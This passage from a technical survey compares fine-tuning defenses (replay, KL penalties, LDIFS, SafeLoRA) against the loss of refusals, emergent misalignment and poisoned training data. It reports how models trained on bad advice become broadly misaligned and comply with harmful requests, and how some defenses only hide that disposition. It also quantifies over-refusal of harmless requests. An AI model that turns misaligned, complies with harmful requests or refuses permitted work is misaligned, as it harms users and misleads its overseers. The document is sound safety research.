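Dark experience replay (DER) stores the original model's outputs along with the examples. These are logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. The loss is

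L = L_user + α · average of ‖f_θ(x) − z‖² over the stored examples

where f_θ(x) are the current logits and z the stored ones. Logits contain more information than a written refusal, because they record how the original model ranked every alternative at each position. Buzzega and colleagues collected them at intervals throughout training. For the safety version, Alssum and colleagues collect them once, from the safety-trained model, and store examples equal in number to 5% of the user's data, or 250 for the mathematics task. DER then kept the attack success rate at 0.5%, and A-GEM at 0.9%.

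Ordinary replay trains on the stored refusals as text, which can have a very different effect. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested the two methods separately by fine-tuning Mistral-7B on programming, German summarization and science questions in turn. They mixed the same 500 stored examples into each task, 350 of them harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers. They compared four training setups: learning from the written answers, matching the original model's logits, both, and neither. The table shows the average change from the original model after all three tasks. The HarmBench classifier judged whether answers were harmful, and the WildGuard classifier judged whether the model refused harmless requests from the OR-Bench-hard test.

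| Use of the stored examples | Attack success rate | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the written answers | −51.1 points | +53.4 points |
| Match the original logits | −5.4 points | +5.1 points |

The logit-matching penalty mostly preserves the original model's behavior, including its faults, such as any tendency to answer harmful requests. Training on written refusals can make a model safer than the original, but here the model also began refusing many harmless requests.

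Both kinds of replay depend on what the trainer stores. Replaying harmful requests does not show the model how to answer a question such as "I'm bored, what should I do?" Adding good answers to ordinary questions might well help, but they would have to represent every kind of question that the bad lesson could affect.

### A KL penalty on a single answer

A small calculation shows how a KL penalty balances new training data against the original model. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the original model gives one of them probability p₀ = 0.01. The user's data contain that answer. If p is its probability after fine-tuning, training minimizes

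−log p + λ · [p log(p/p₀) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))]

The first term rewards learning the answer, and the bracket is the KL penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives −1/p + λ(logit p − logit p₀) = 0, where logit p means log(p/(1 − p)). The best value of p therefore satisfies

logit p = logit p₀ + 1/(λp)

This has no simple closed-form solution, but it is easy to solve numerically, and the solution is unique because the loss is convex. The table gives the solution for three starting probabilities.

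| Probability before fine-tuning | After, with λ = 0.1 | After, with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | above 0.999 | 0.78 |
| 0.01 | 0.996 | 0.28 |
| 0.0001 | 0.89 | 0.14 |

The weak penalty hardly prevents the model from learning the 1% answer. The strong one limits that answer's probability to 28%, which is still 28 times its starting value. The equation uses only the answer's starting probability, not whether the answer is correct or safe. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on a new, correct dosage, and someone else fine-tunes it on a dangerous one. If the original model gave each dosage a probability of 1%, both end up with the same probability under the same penalty.

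The numbers depend on the direction of the penalty. Kaczér and colleagues write the trained model first, which suggests the direction used above, while Buzzega and colleagues put the old model first when they derive DER. With the old model first, the solution is p = (1 + λp₀)/(1 + λ), or about 0.91 at λ = 0.1 and just over 0.5 at λ = 1. This is a weighted average of the user's answer and the original model's probabilities, so in this simple case the penalty has the same effect as mixing the original model's answers into the training data. The penalty still applies equally to harmful and useful answers.

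Kaczér and colleagues found that a KL penalty kept a model from learning some harmless tasks but not others. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on algebra exercises that swap the meanings of the arithmetic signs. Ordinary fine-tuning produced exactly correct answers 30% to 38% of the time on the three swapped versions, while a KL penalty with λ = 0.1 left the model at 0% or 1%, no better than before training. But the same penalty didn't stop the model from learning to answer questions in Faroese. The model scored 44.6% with the penalty, 41.6% without it, and zero before training. The Faroese answers are passages copied from a given text, so many of their tokens may not have been very improbable before training.

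The complete failure on the swapped signs is worse than expected from the calculation, in which even an answer that starts with a probability of one in a million reaches about 0.69 with λ = 0.1. This could be partly because real answers have many tokens, each with its own penalty. If an answer needed ten tokens in a row, each with a probability of 0.69, the chance of getting all of them right would be about 2%. Training also stops after a fixed number of steps and may never reach the best value of p.

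The bigger omission is that the calculation doesn't account for a real model using the same weights for every prompt. In the calculation, learning one answer has no effect on any other prompt, so neither forgetting nor emergent misalignment could occur. In a real model, a penalty on the user's prompts might stabilize the weights that produce refusals, as the results of Mukhoti and colleagues suggest for images. Or training might make a small change that satisfies the penalty but still alters answers to other prompts. We can't tell from the formula which will happen.

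### Predictions

The simple scheme introduced at the start predicted that anchoring works against forgetting and fails against an acquired disposition. The mechanisms support narrower predictions, each of which could turn out to be wrong.

1. **Harmless fine-tuning.** Constraints on stored safety examples preserve refusals better than constraints on the user's data, when both allow the model to learn the task equally well. A KL penalty or LDIFS that did as well without safety data would contradict this.

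2. **Bad advice and stored refusals.** When the stored examples are only refusals, A-GEM and DER keep the attack success rate low but leave broad misalignment on ordinary questions almost as high as it is without a defense. A large drop in broad misalignment would contradict this.

3. **Bad advice and a KL penalty.** The penalty reduces broad misalignment only as far as it also stops the model from learning the narrow bad advice, and it slows equally improbable harmless lessons by about as much. The prediction fails if some value of λ prevents the broad misbehaviour and leaves the narrow lesson fully learned.

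4. **Growing amounts of poison.** On poisoned data, a constraint on the user's data covers the harmful requests in the training set. Adding more of them increases the pressure to comply and the penalty in the same proportion, so the protection should not depend much on their share. A fixed set of stored refusals has no such compensation and should protect less as the share rises. The reverse pattern would show that shared weights matter more than the balance on each prompt.

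5. **Matching the original model.** A defense that only matches the original model's outputs leaves the attack success rate near the original's, whatever that was. Training on written refusals can push it well below, at the cost of more over-refusal. A method that matched outputs and made a poorly protected model much safer would contradict this.

6. **SafeLoRA.** The projection protects less when the data train the model to comply with harmful requests than when the data are harmless, because an update that reverses safety training can lie in the subspace that the projection keeps. Equal protection in both cases would contradict this.

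## Does anchoring prevent emergent misalignment?

Kaczér and colleagues tested two anchoring defenses against emergent misalignment and found that one prevented most of it while the other made almost no difference. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets, one of insecure code and three of subtly harmful answers to innocent legal, medical and security questions. Training took one pass through each dataset's 5,400 examples. They then ran the standard misalignment test, which asks eight open-ended questions in three formats each, and used GPT-4o mini to judge the answers.

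The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers. The last two rows are forms of replay, in which the trainer adds examples of good answers to harmless requests, numbering 5% of the bad examples.

| Training | Insecure code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Good answers only | 1.34 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Bad answers, no defense | 4.01 | 25.29 | 19.75 | 26.25 |
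| LDIFS | 3.64 | 26.75 | 20.21 | 24.42 |
| KL penalty | 0.38 | 2.21 | 1.58 | 2.04 |
| Persona vector | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.75 |
| Inoculation prompting | 1.92 | 16.46 | 9.75 | 17.88 |
| Random safety data | 0.58 | 2.33 | 4.42 | 1.38 |
| Selected safety data | 0.30 | 0.79 | 1.48 | 1.26 |

The KL penalty, which resists changes in output probabilities, cut misalignment by 90% to 92% on every dataset. LDIFS, which resists changes in activations, had little effect. The KL penalty also did much better than inoculation prompting, a defense designed for this problem.

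Each figure comes from a single training run. For the KL penalty on legal data, Kaczér and colleagues report 2.21% in their main results and 2.96% in a separate test of the same setting, so small differences between defenses mean little. The gap between the two anchors is far too large to be this kind of noise. The choice of judge could also matter, since *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that re-scoring identical answers with a different judge or threshold substantially changes measured misalignment. When Kaczér and colleagues re-scored some of their answers with GPT-4o, the absolute scores changed, but the ranking of the defenses stayed the same.

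The KL penalty worked on a larger model too. Without a defense, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave misaligned answers 35.4% of the time after the medical data and 40.8% after the legal data. The penalty lowered these rates to 2.5% and 5.8%. Inoculation prompting was much more effective at this size and lowered them to 5.8% and 4.5%. The 32B results don't include LDIFS.

### Why the two anchors gave opposite results

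The LDIFS penalty seems to have barely constrained the model. Kaczér and colleagues tried five strengths, the largest a hundred times the smallest, and misalignment after training on the medical data stayed between 20.2% and 21.7%. With the penalty, the model also learned both the bad medical advice and arithmetic with redefined signs as well as it did without a defense. The experiment therefore shows that LDIFS fails at these strengths, but not what would happen if a model's activations did stay close to the original's.

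LDIFS may have failed because its penalty was too weak, though this is conjecture. A squared distance between activations depends on the size of the activations and on whether the software sums or averages thousands of numbers, so a strength of 1 can be weak in one setup and strong in another. The KL divergence has the same units as the training loss, which makes it easier to choose an effective strength. A much stronger LDIFS penalty might have worked, but it might also have stopped the model from learning anything.

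Another possibility is that LDIFS protects every direction in the activations equally, while misalignment depends on only a few of them. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) provides some evidence for this. After ordinary LoRA training, a Qwen2.5 model gave misaligned answers 4.75% of the time. Keeping the fine-tuning perpendicular to a misalignment persona direction lowered this to 1.6%, while a control with a random direction left it at 4.4%. These rates come from 800 answers, so the drop from 4.75% to 1.6% is from roughly 38 misaligned answers to 13.

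*BLOCK-EM* (2026) identified a small set of internal features that control the misaligned behaviour, then penalized the model for strengthening them during fine-tuning. This reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% across six training domains without making the model worse at the task. A constraint on activations can therefore work when it covers the right features. But methods like this are disposition-targeting defenses, because someone has to find the bad trait first. A strong enough general penalty would also keep those features from changing, so the choice of direction can't fully explain the LDIFS result.

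### What the KL penalty costs

A defense could prevent misalignment by preventing the model from learning. To check for this, Kaczér and colleagues also tested each model on 30 held-out questions from its own training domain, where an undefended model gives the kind of bad answer it was trained on. They count a high rate of these bad answers as a success because it means the model learned its narrow task. Such a model occasionally has legitimate uses. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* gives the example of a model that writes convincing but wrong medical advice to test medical students, then grades their replies honestly.

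The next table shows how the strength of the KL penalty, λ, affected the 7B model. "Broad" is the percentage of misaligned answers to the 24 general questions, and "narrow" is the percentage on the held-out questions.

| λ | Code, broad | Code, narrow | Medical, broad | Medical, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 51.6 | 19.8 | 51.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 52.5 | 15.4 | 53.4 |
| 0.03 | 0.5 | 50.2 | 10.3 | 52.5 |
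| 0.1 | 0.4 | 25.7 | 1.6 | 35.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.04 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

For insecure code, a penalty of 0.03 removed 87% of the broad misalignment and left the narrow skill almost intact. For medical advice, the same penalty removed only about half of the broad misalignment. Reducing it below 2% required a penalty of 0.1, which also lowered the narrow score by almost a third. The tradeoff was worse for the legal and security data, where a penalty of 0.1 lowered the narrow score by about 60% on each.

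The penalty may have interfered more with learning from the three advice datasets than the misalignment rates show. An answer that the judge rates incoherent can't count as misaligned, and the judge rated 43.7% of answers to held-out security questions incoherent when the model was trained on bad security advice, compared with 0.2% when it was trained on good security advice. The judge probably rated many answers incoherent because they gave bad advice. Counting misaligned and incoherent answers together, the penalty of 0.1 reduced them from 60.6% to 9.5% on security questions and from 83.8% to 39.3% on medical ones. This problem doesn't affect the code results, since training on secure and insecure code produced about the same share of incoherent answers.

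The KL penalty interfered with learning most clearly in arithmetic exercises with redefined signs, which the model could not learn under a penalty of 0.1. In one version, plus and times trade meanings, so (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 equals 8 instead of 10. When the signs kept their usual meanings, the model scored 48.2% with the penalty, compared with 37.0% under ordinary training. The penalty was harmful only when the task required the model to contradict what it already knew. The model could learn every version with persona vectors, inoculation prompting or replay.

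Kaczér and colleagues report the arithmetic results only for a penalty of 0.1. A penalty of 0.03 barely hindered the model from learning to write insecure code, so a weaker penalty might have let it learn the new signs too.

On the Faroese questions, by contrast, the model scored slightly higher with the penalty, at 44.6%. That result is from one run, but five repeats of the undefended training gave an average score of 40.7% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, so the gain may well be real. It is unclear which of the two tasks is more typical of what customers want. The penalty probably won't interfere much with training a model to write in a company's house style, but it might prevent the model from learning a company's unfamiliar uses of familiar terms.

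The disposition-targeting defenses can also interfere with narrow learning. On the 32B model and the medical data, the narrow score was 64.3% with no defense, 37.7% with the KL penalty, and 3.2% with the persona vector. One would expect the vector to interfere less than the penalty, because it is supposed to block one trait while the penalty resists every change. Perhaps a vector for "evil" also covers the intention behind harmful advice, so training with it removes the pressure to learn the advice.

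### Safety data as examples or as a constraint

Replay worked well in these experiments even though the added examples were not about refusing. Kaczér and colleagues took them from the harmless part of WildGuardMix, a mostly synthetic collection of requests and answers. Adding 270 randomly chosen examples to the 5,400 bad medical ones cut misalignment from 19.75% to 4.42%.

They then tried to choose better examples. For each candidate answer, they computed the average loss per token under the original model, L_safe, and under several deliberately misaligned models, L_mis. They ranked the candidates by

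s = (L_mis − L_safe) / (L_safe + ε)

where ε is a small constant that keeps answers with an unusually low L_safe from dominating the ranking. A high score means that a misaligned model finds the answer much less probable than the original model does, so training on it should push the model away from misalignment. To keep the test fair, they never used a misaligned model that had trained on the dataset they were defending against.

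Many of the top-ranked answers were refusals. The refusals made the model's answers to general questions less coherent, so Kaczér and colleagues filtered out replies with words such as "sorry" or "cannot" near the beginning. The filter's effect on the 32B model is relevant to whether refusals can protect against a bad disposition. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers with 5% safety data.

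| Safety data | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 35.4 | 40.8 |
| Random | 3.2 | 11.3 | 5.3 |
| Selected, with refusals | 13.8 | 16.7 | 14.4 |
| Selected, without refusals | 4.0 | 7.9 | 5.7 |

The selection with refusals protected the model least, though it still removed more than half of the misalignment. When Kaczér and colleagues increased the safety data to 20%, the misalignment rates for this selection fell to between 0.9% and 2.8%. Examples of ordinary good behaviour therefore seem more useful here than refusals, but refusals may still have some use. The random examples did about as well as the filtered selection on two of the three datasets, which weakens the case Kaczér and colleagues make for their selection method.

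Their preference for replay over the KL penalty also depends on how incoherent answers are counted. After fine-tuning on the medical data with selected safety data mixed in, the 7B model gave misaligned answers to 1.5% of the general questions and incoherent answers to 10.6%. With the KL penalty instead, the rates were 1.6% and 0.5%. If some of the incoherent answers are also harmful, replay protects less than the main table suggests. Having the original model write the answers to the added requests can reduce incoherence. On the 32B model, this kept incoherence at 4.3% after fine-tuning on the medical data, compared with 7.4% for random safety data, with almost the same rate of misalignment.

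A trainer can also use such examples for a KL penalty instead of training on their answers. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues trained a model on bad medical advice while penalizing changes in its output on advice from other fields. The models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. Without the penalty, the rates were about 60% and 40%. When they instead mixed good advice from other fields into the training data, the model became broadly misaligned even when only a sixth of the data was bad. Reducing the bad advice to a twelfth of the data prevented this, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

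Another group got a similar result with Qwen3-8B and harmful medical advice. Mixing about 300 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers into the training data did not prevent broad misalignment, and giving them enough weight to prevent it made the model worse at its task. A KL penalty on the same examples gave a better balance and outperformed more elaborate methods. But the comparison may have been unfair to mixing. The examples came from a collection of preferred and rejected answers, and some of the preferred answers were good only by comparison. The KL penalty depends less on the quality of the written answers because it compares the model with the original version. Mixing in a more varied safety dataset gave better results.

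These failures of mixing are hard to reconcile with the success of 5% replay in the experiments by Kaczér and colleagues. Different standards may explain part of the discrepancy. The Qwen3-8B experiment counted any answer that scored below 80 for alignment as misaligned, compared with 30 for Kaczér and colleagues, and Soligo and colleagues were aiming for no misalignment at all. The kind of safety data probably matters too. WildGuardMix covers a wide range of everyday requests, while good advice from other fields resembles the bad advice in form. None of these comparisons seems to have controlled for answer length, which mattered in the experiments by Rao and colleagues.

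### When the penalty is lifted

Soligo and colleagues also tested whether a model stays narrowly misaligned without the penalty. They first trained a model with the penalty until it gave bad medical advice but behaved well elsewhere. Then they removed the penalty and continued training on the same data. The model became broadly misaligned, both when they trained LoRA adapters and when they trained a steering vector, a single set of numbers added to the model's activations.

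Soligo and colleagues argue that general misalignment is easier to learn than narrow misalignment. It achieved a lower loss on the medical training data with a smaller change to the weights, and adding random noise to the trained weights damaged it less. A plausible explanation, which they have not yet tested, is that only a narrowly misaligned model has to work out when to be bad. Each time it failed to recognize a medical question, it would assign a low probability to the bad answer and get a large loss.

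The return of broad misalignment after the penalty is removed doesn't prove that the disposition was there all along, because training on bad data with no defense makes an ordinary model misaligned too. A better test would compare how many training steps the previously protected model and a fresh model need to become misaligned. If the previously protected model needs far fewer, it had probably already learned part of the disposition.

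In a more informative test, they took models that had trained with a weak penalty and appeared to have no broad misalignment. When they multiplied the changes that fine-tuning had made to these models' weights, broad misalignment appeared. The models had learned the disposition, but too weakly for it to show on the usual questions. With a stronger penalty, multiplying the changes did not produce broad misalignment. Depending on its strength, a KL penalty can therefore either hide a bad disposition or prevent it, and a standard evaluation doesn't show which has happened.

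There is also evidence that a trait can remain absent after the penalty ends. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, had one model write solutions to mathematics problems in French, then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on them for three passes. They asked Qwen 100 unrelated questions in English. The table shows how often it answered in French, averaged over training, and its accuracy on the mathematics problems.

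| KL penalty (λ = 1) | Answers in French | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| First pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |
| Throughout | 4.3% | 38.2% |

Before training, the language classifier already labelled 5.5% of the answers as French, so a penalty during the first pass kept nearly all of the habit out. Even after two more passes over the same French data without the penalty, the model hardly picked it up. It also learned the mathematics almost as well as without a defense. Yanagisawa and colleagues got similar results when they tried to keep a model from picking up another model's favourite animal. They don't know why an early penalty works. One guess is that the model learns the useful part of the task first, which leaves less loss to push it toward the trait.

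Answering in French is very different from giving malicious advice, though. The researchers tried to study misalignment in the same way but could not reliably produce it in their models. Training data that directly teach harmful answers may also exert stronger sustained pressure than data that carry a trait by accident. In *BLOCK-EM*, misalignment returned during prolonged training despite the constraint, apparently because the model learned to bypass the blocked features.

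### Early stopping and lower learning rates

The simplest way to keep a model close to the original is to train it less. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and on secure code, and compared the two versions of each model at several points during training. The models completed 240 sentences, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. A model counted as emergently misaligned if it scored significantly worse after insecure code than after secure code. This happened in seven runs across five models, but only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both of their runs.

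At the latest point in each run when the difference was not yet significant, the model had learned an average of 93% of what it would eventually learn about writing insecure code. In five of the seven runs, it had learned at least 90%. DeepSeek-V3.1 had almost finished learning the task after 8 of 40 steps and became misaligned later.

These figures are somewhat optimistic. A difference that isn't statistically significant can still be real, and picking the latest checkpoint without a significant difference favours checkpoints that happened to score well. The method also failed on bad medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after 39% of the improvement in training loss, and none could reach 90% of that improvement without misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that medical advice is too close in meaning to the safety questions in their test. If so, the test partly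 measured the narrow behaviour the models were trained on.

OpenAI doesn't give customers access to intermediate versions of a model, so the GPT-4o experiment lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default instead of stopping early. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. But Zhang and colleagues tried several learning schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. The two results may be compatible, because a model's loss can keep falling after its measured skill has levelled off. Lower learning rates and early stopping may work only because they forgo that last reduction in loss.

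Schreiber and Goldstein also checked whether early stopping prevents misalignment or only hides it. They gave their models hostile instructions, such as to be evil, and counted the completions that scored 3 or less. Under the "evil" instructions, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave such completions 45% of the time, closer to the model trained on secure code (36%) than to the model fully trained on insecure code (74%). The early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave them 43% to 48% of the time across three sets of hostile instructions, close to the fully trained model's 52% to 53% and far above the secure-code model's 21% to 27%. Early stopping therefore seems to have prevented misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 but only hidden it in Qwen3-235B.

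### Which predictions held?

The simple scheme predicted that anchoring would fail against an acquired disposition. Results with the KL penalty contradict this prediction. LDIFS did fail, as predicted, but only because it had so little effect on training, so its failure is not evidence about the cause of the misalignment.

The narrower prediction about bad advice was that a KL penalty reduces broad misalignment only as far as it stops the model from learning the narrow lesson. This was wrong for insecure code, where most of the broad misalignment disappeared with almost no loss of the narrow skill. It was partly right for the advice datasets. A weak penalty on the medical data halved broad misalignment with no measured loss of narrow learning, but nearly eliminating broad misalignment always reduced narrow learning too. The arithmetic results fit the other half of the prediction, that the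 penalty also slows the learning of harmless lessons. They don't show that it slows harmless lessons as much as harmful ones, because nobody measured how improbable each kind of answer was initially.

It is still unclear whether stored refusals alone would leave broad misalignment almost unchanged, as predicted. The refusal-heavy replay on the 32B model gives the prediction some support, because refusals helped less than ordinary good answers did. But that replay also included other examples, and it still reduced misalignment by more than predicted.

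The KL penalty might remove the bad disposition or only hold back learning. If it only slowed all learning equally, broad and narrow misalignment should fall by the same proportion. On the medical data, a penalty of 0.1 left 69% of the narrow score, so the broad rate should have been about 14%, but it was 1.6%. This gap suggests that the penalty does more than slow learning. However, broad misalignment may appear only after a model has learned most of the narrow task, or only once its average answer is bad enough to fall below the judge's threshold. Ruling this out would require comparing the defended model with an undefended one stopped at the same narrow score.

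Soligo and colleagues offer a possible reason for the difference. Measured by KL divergence, their broadly misaligned models had moved about twice as far from the original as their narrowly misaligned ones, even on medical questions. A penalty on the medical data alone would then fall more heavily on the broad solution than on the narrow one. This would explain how Kaczér and colleagues could protect a model's answers to general questions without applying the penalty to any such questions. It would also explain why the protection can end when the penalty does. The bad data still push the model toward the broad solution, and the penalty outweighs that push only while it is active.

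## Do defenses against forgetting hold when the training data contain harmful examples?

Some do. When Alssum and colleagues mixed harmful requests and answers into the fine-tuning data, dark experience replay (DER) kept nearly all of a model's refusals, while A-GEM lost some of its effectiveness. Learning without forgetting appeared to work when a tenth of the data was harmful but failed at a fifth.

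Poisoned data are only a partial test of how anchoring handles a cause it doesn't target. Under the simple scheme, anchoring should help with the forgetting caused by the ordinary task, but not with the compliance the model learns from the harmful examples.

### The same defenses on clean and poisoned data

Alssum and colleagues fine-tuned their safety-trained LLaMA2-7B with LoRA for three passes over 5,000 mathematics problems, 5,000 sentences from film reviews or 10,000 Python exercises. For the poisoned versions, they replaced 10% of the data with harmful requests and answers from the public BeaverTails dataset. They tested the models on AdvBench, DirectHarm and HEx-PHI, and used Llama-Guard-3-8B to judge the responses.

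The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over the three test sets. A dash means that they report no such run.

| Defense | Maths, clean | Maths, 10% poison | Reviews, clean | Reviews, 10% poison | Code, clean | Code, 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 76.7 | 6.2 | 78.3 | 46.4 | 86.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 | – | 1.6 | – | 8.7 | – |
| MagMax | 16.0 | – | 2.2 | – | 9.3 | – |
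| Learning without forgetting | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 16.6 | 1.6 | 15.0 | 0.4 | 6.8 |
| DER | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Refresh learning | 0.2 | – | 0.2 | – | 0.0 | – |
| SafeInstr | – | 5.8 | – | 6.4 | – | 7.2 |
| Lisa | 0.0 | 1.8 | – | 6.6 | – | 1.2 |
| SafeLoRA | – | 24.4 | – | 72.4 | – | 35.5 |

Four of these methods have not come up earlier in this report. After fine-tuning, MagMax compares each weight in the safety-trained and fine-tuned models and keeps the value further from the pre-trained one. Refresh learning replays stored refusals and adds a brief "unlearning" step before each training step. SafeInstr mixes written safety examples into the user's data, and Lisa also uses safety data during fine-tuning.

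Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a defense against forgetting, but a model trained with it on harmless mathematics still answered 44.8% of harmful requests. The model learned the mathematics almost as well as it did without a defense (23.8% of problems correct, compared with 24.8%), so EWC's penalty on weight changes seems to have been too weak or to have protected the wrong weights. Because a defense can fail against the kind of erosion it was built for, a failure on poisoned data doesn't by itself show that the defense targeted the wrong cause.

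On clean data, constraints on stored safety examples preserved safety somewhat better than the constraint on the user's data, as their mechanisms suggested they would. Two comparisons are especially fair because the models learned the task about equally well. On film reviews, DER had an attack success rate of 0.7% and learning without forgetting had 2.1%, with accuracies of 94.4% and 94.5%. On code, the attack success rates were 0.5% and 4.3%, and both methods scored 18.9% on the task. The gaps are small, though, and Alssum and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between runs.

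A-GEM did nearly as well as DER on clean data but much worse on poisoned data. Alssum and colleagues point to earlier findings that methods like A-GEM struggle when two objectives conflict, as refusing and complying do. Judging by the formulas, a more specific reason may be that A-GEM only corrects training steps that conflict with the stored refusals. If the model's refusals weaken anyway, A-GEM doesn't push the model back toward them, while DER's penalty does. With 10% poison and batches of five examples, about 41% of training steps would include at least one harmful answer, so small losses in refusal could accumulate.

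The figures for learning without forgetting call for more caution. Its attack success rate was the same on clean and poisoned data for all three tasks, to one decimal place, while every other defense with results for both got worse. Its task scores were also identical on mathematics and film reviews, and fell only on programming, from 18.9% to 18.3%. Alssum and colleagues don't explain the matching figures. In a separate comparison, they give the attack success rate on clean mathematics data as 2.8% instead of 2.7%. Until someone repeats these runs, the results at 10% poison are weak evidence that the method resists harmful data.

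### A larger share of harmful examples

Alssum and colleagues then raised the share of harmful examples in the mathematics training data and tested the three defenses that had best balanced safety and usefulness. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

| Defense | Clean | 10% poison | 20% poison | 30% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 84.8 |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.8 | 2.7 | 55.6 | 59.9 |
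| Lisa | 0.0 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 7.1 |
| DER | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

This is nearly the reverse of the earlier prediction that a penalty on the user's data would keep protecting the model as the share of harmful examples rose, while a fixed set of stored refusals would protect it less. DER, which uses stored refusals, weakened slightly, but learning without forgetting, which uses the penalty, lost most of its protection as the share rose from 10% to 20%.

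The prediction may have failed because it was based on the end points of training, without accounting for the time needed to reach them. The mathematics set always had 5,000 examples, so the model saw 500 harmful ones per pass at 10% poison and 1,000 at 20%. If the penalty only slowed the learning of harmful answers, a model might stay safe at 10% because training stopped before it learned them. Training for twice as long at 10% would test this. Alssum and colleagues prefer another explanation, that a fine-tuned model has trouble matching the original when its training data differ greatly from the original's, but they didn't test it either.

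DER may hold up because it applies its penalty to harmful requests other than the poisoned ones, and the only target for those requests is the original model's output. In learning without forgetting, the training loss and the penalty conflict because they apply to the same harmful requests. A model trained with DER could satisfy both the training loss and the penalty by learning the poisoned answers as exceptions and still refusing requests it hasn't seen, like those in the tests. One could check this by giving a DER-trained model the harmful requests from its training set.

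DER also needed few stored examples. At 30% poison, the trainer had 250 stored examples and 1,500 harmful pairs. At 10% poison, cutting the stored examples from 250 to 50 raised the attack success rate only from 2.3% to 3.5%, although harmful pairs then outnumbered stored examples by ten to one. It is hard to judge whether DER harmed the model's math ability. At 30% poison, the DER model solved 20.6% of the test problems and the undefended model solved 21.4%, a difference of four problems out of 500.

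The model refused more harmless requests with the defenses that use safety data than with no defense. Alssum and colleagues measured this on XSTest and two parts of OR-Bench, using the WildGuard classifier to identify refusals. After training on mathematics data with 10% harmful examples, the model refused 1.3% of harmless requests with no defense, 3.0% with learning without forgetting, 14.4% with DER and 18.0% with Lisa. The comparison doesn't include the safety-trained model before fine-tuning, so DER may have added refusals or just preserved those the model already made.

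On other models, learning without forgetting looked weaker than DER even in the standard comparison. After mathematics training, its attack success rate was 12.5% on Mistral-7B and 11.1% on Gemma-2B, compared with 7.1% and 4.0% for DER. It also cut Mistral's mathematics score from 49.8% to 36.6%, while DER cut it only to 48.2%. Alssum and colleagues don't state how much poison, if any, the training data for these runs contained.

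### SafeLoRA stops forgetting better than trained compliance

The SafeLoRA results fit the simple scheme best. SafeLoRA's projection can let through updates that reverse safety training, so the method should remove less of the harm caused by poisoned data.

The three tasks allow a rough check because poison accounts for very different amounts of the damage in each. With no defense, subtracting the attack success rate after fine-tuning on clean data from the rate after fine-tuning on poisoned data gives an estimate of how much the poison added.

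| Task | Added by poison | Remaining with SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 10.7 points | 24.4% |
| Code | 40.5 points | 35.5% |
| Film reviews | 72.1 points | 72.4% |

SafeLoRA left the most harm on the task where the harmful examples had caused the most. It barely reduced harm in the film-review model, which had lost few refusals to the task itself. Three tasks are too few to establish a pattern, and the subtraction assumes that the effects of forgetting and trained compliance add up. A proper test would also need SafeLoRA runs on the clean versions of the same tasks.

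Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied SafeLoRA to different models after harmless training. SafeLoRA replaces an update with its projected version only if the similarity between the two is at or below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it lowered the average attack success rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 38.3% to 20.3%, but the rate for Mistral-7B-Instruct rose from 69.6% to 72.4%. In a single Mistral sequence, raising the threshold to 1.0 cut the rate from 77.5% to 50.4%, about the same as the original model's. So SafeLoRA can also fail on harmless data, depending on the threshold, and a better threshold might have helped with the poisoned film reviews too.

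### Does replay preserve refusals or teach them again?

A defense that only helped a model remember its earlier behavior would have no obvious advantage over data that teach it to comply with harmful requests. Replay may do more, because the stored examples can also teach the model to refuse. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment helps distinguish remembering from new learning, because it separated training on written answers from matching the original logits. DER, as Alssum and colleagues used it, only matches logits.

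The next table gives the final attack success and over-refusal rates for Mistral and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent, averaged over three task orders. The HarmBench classifier scored attack success, and WildGuard scored over-refusal on harmless but difficult OR-Bench requests.

| Training | Mistral, attack success | Mistral, over-refusal | Llama, attack success | Llama, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
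| Original model | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| No defense | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Match original logits | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Learn written answers | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

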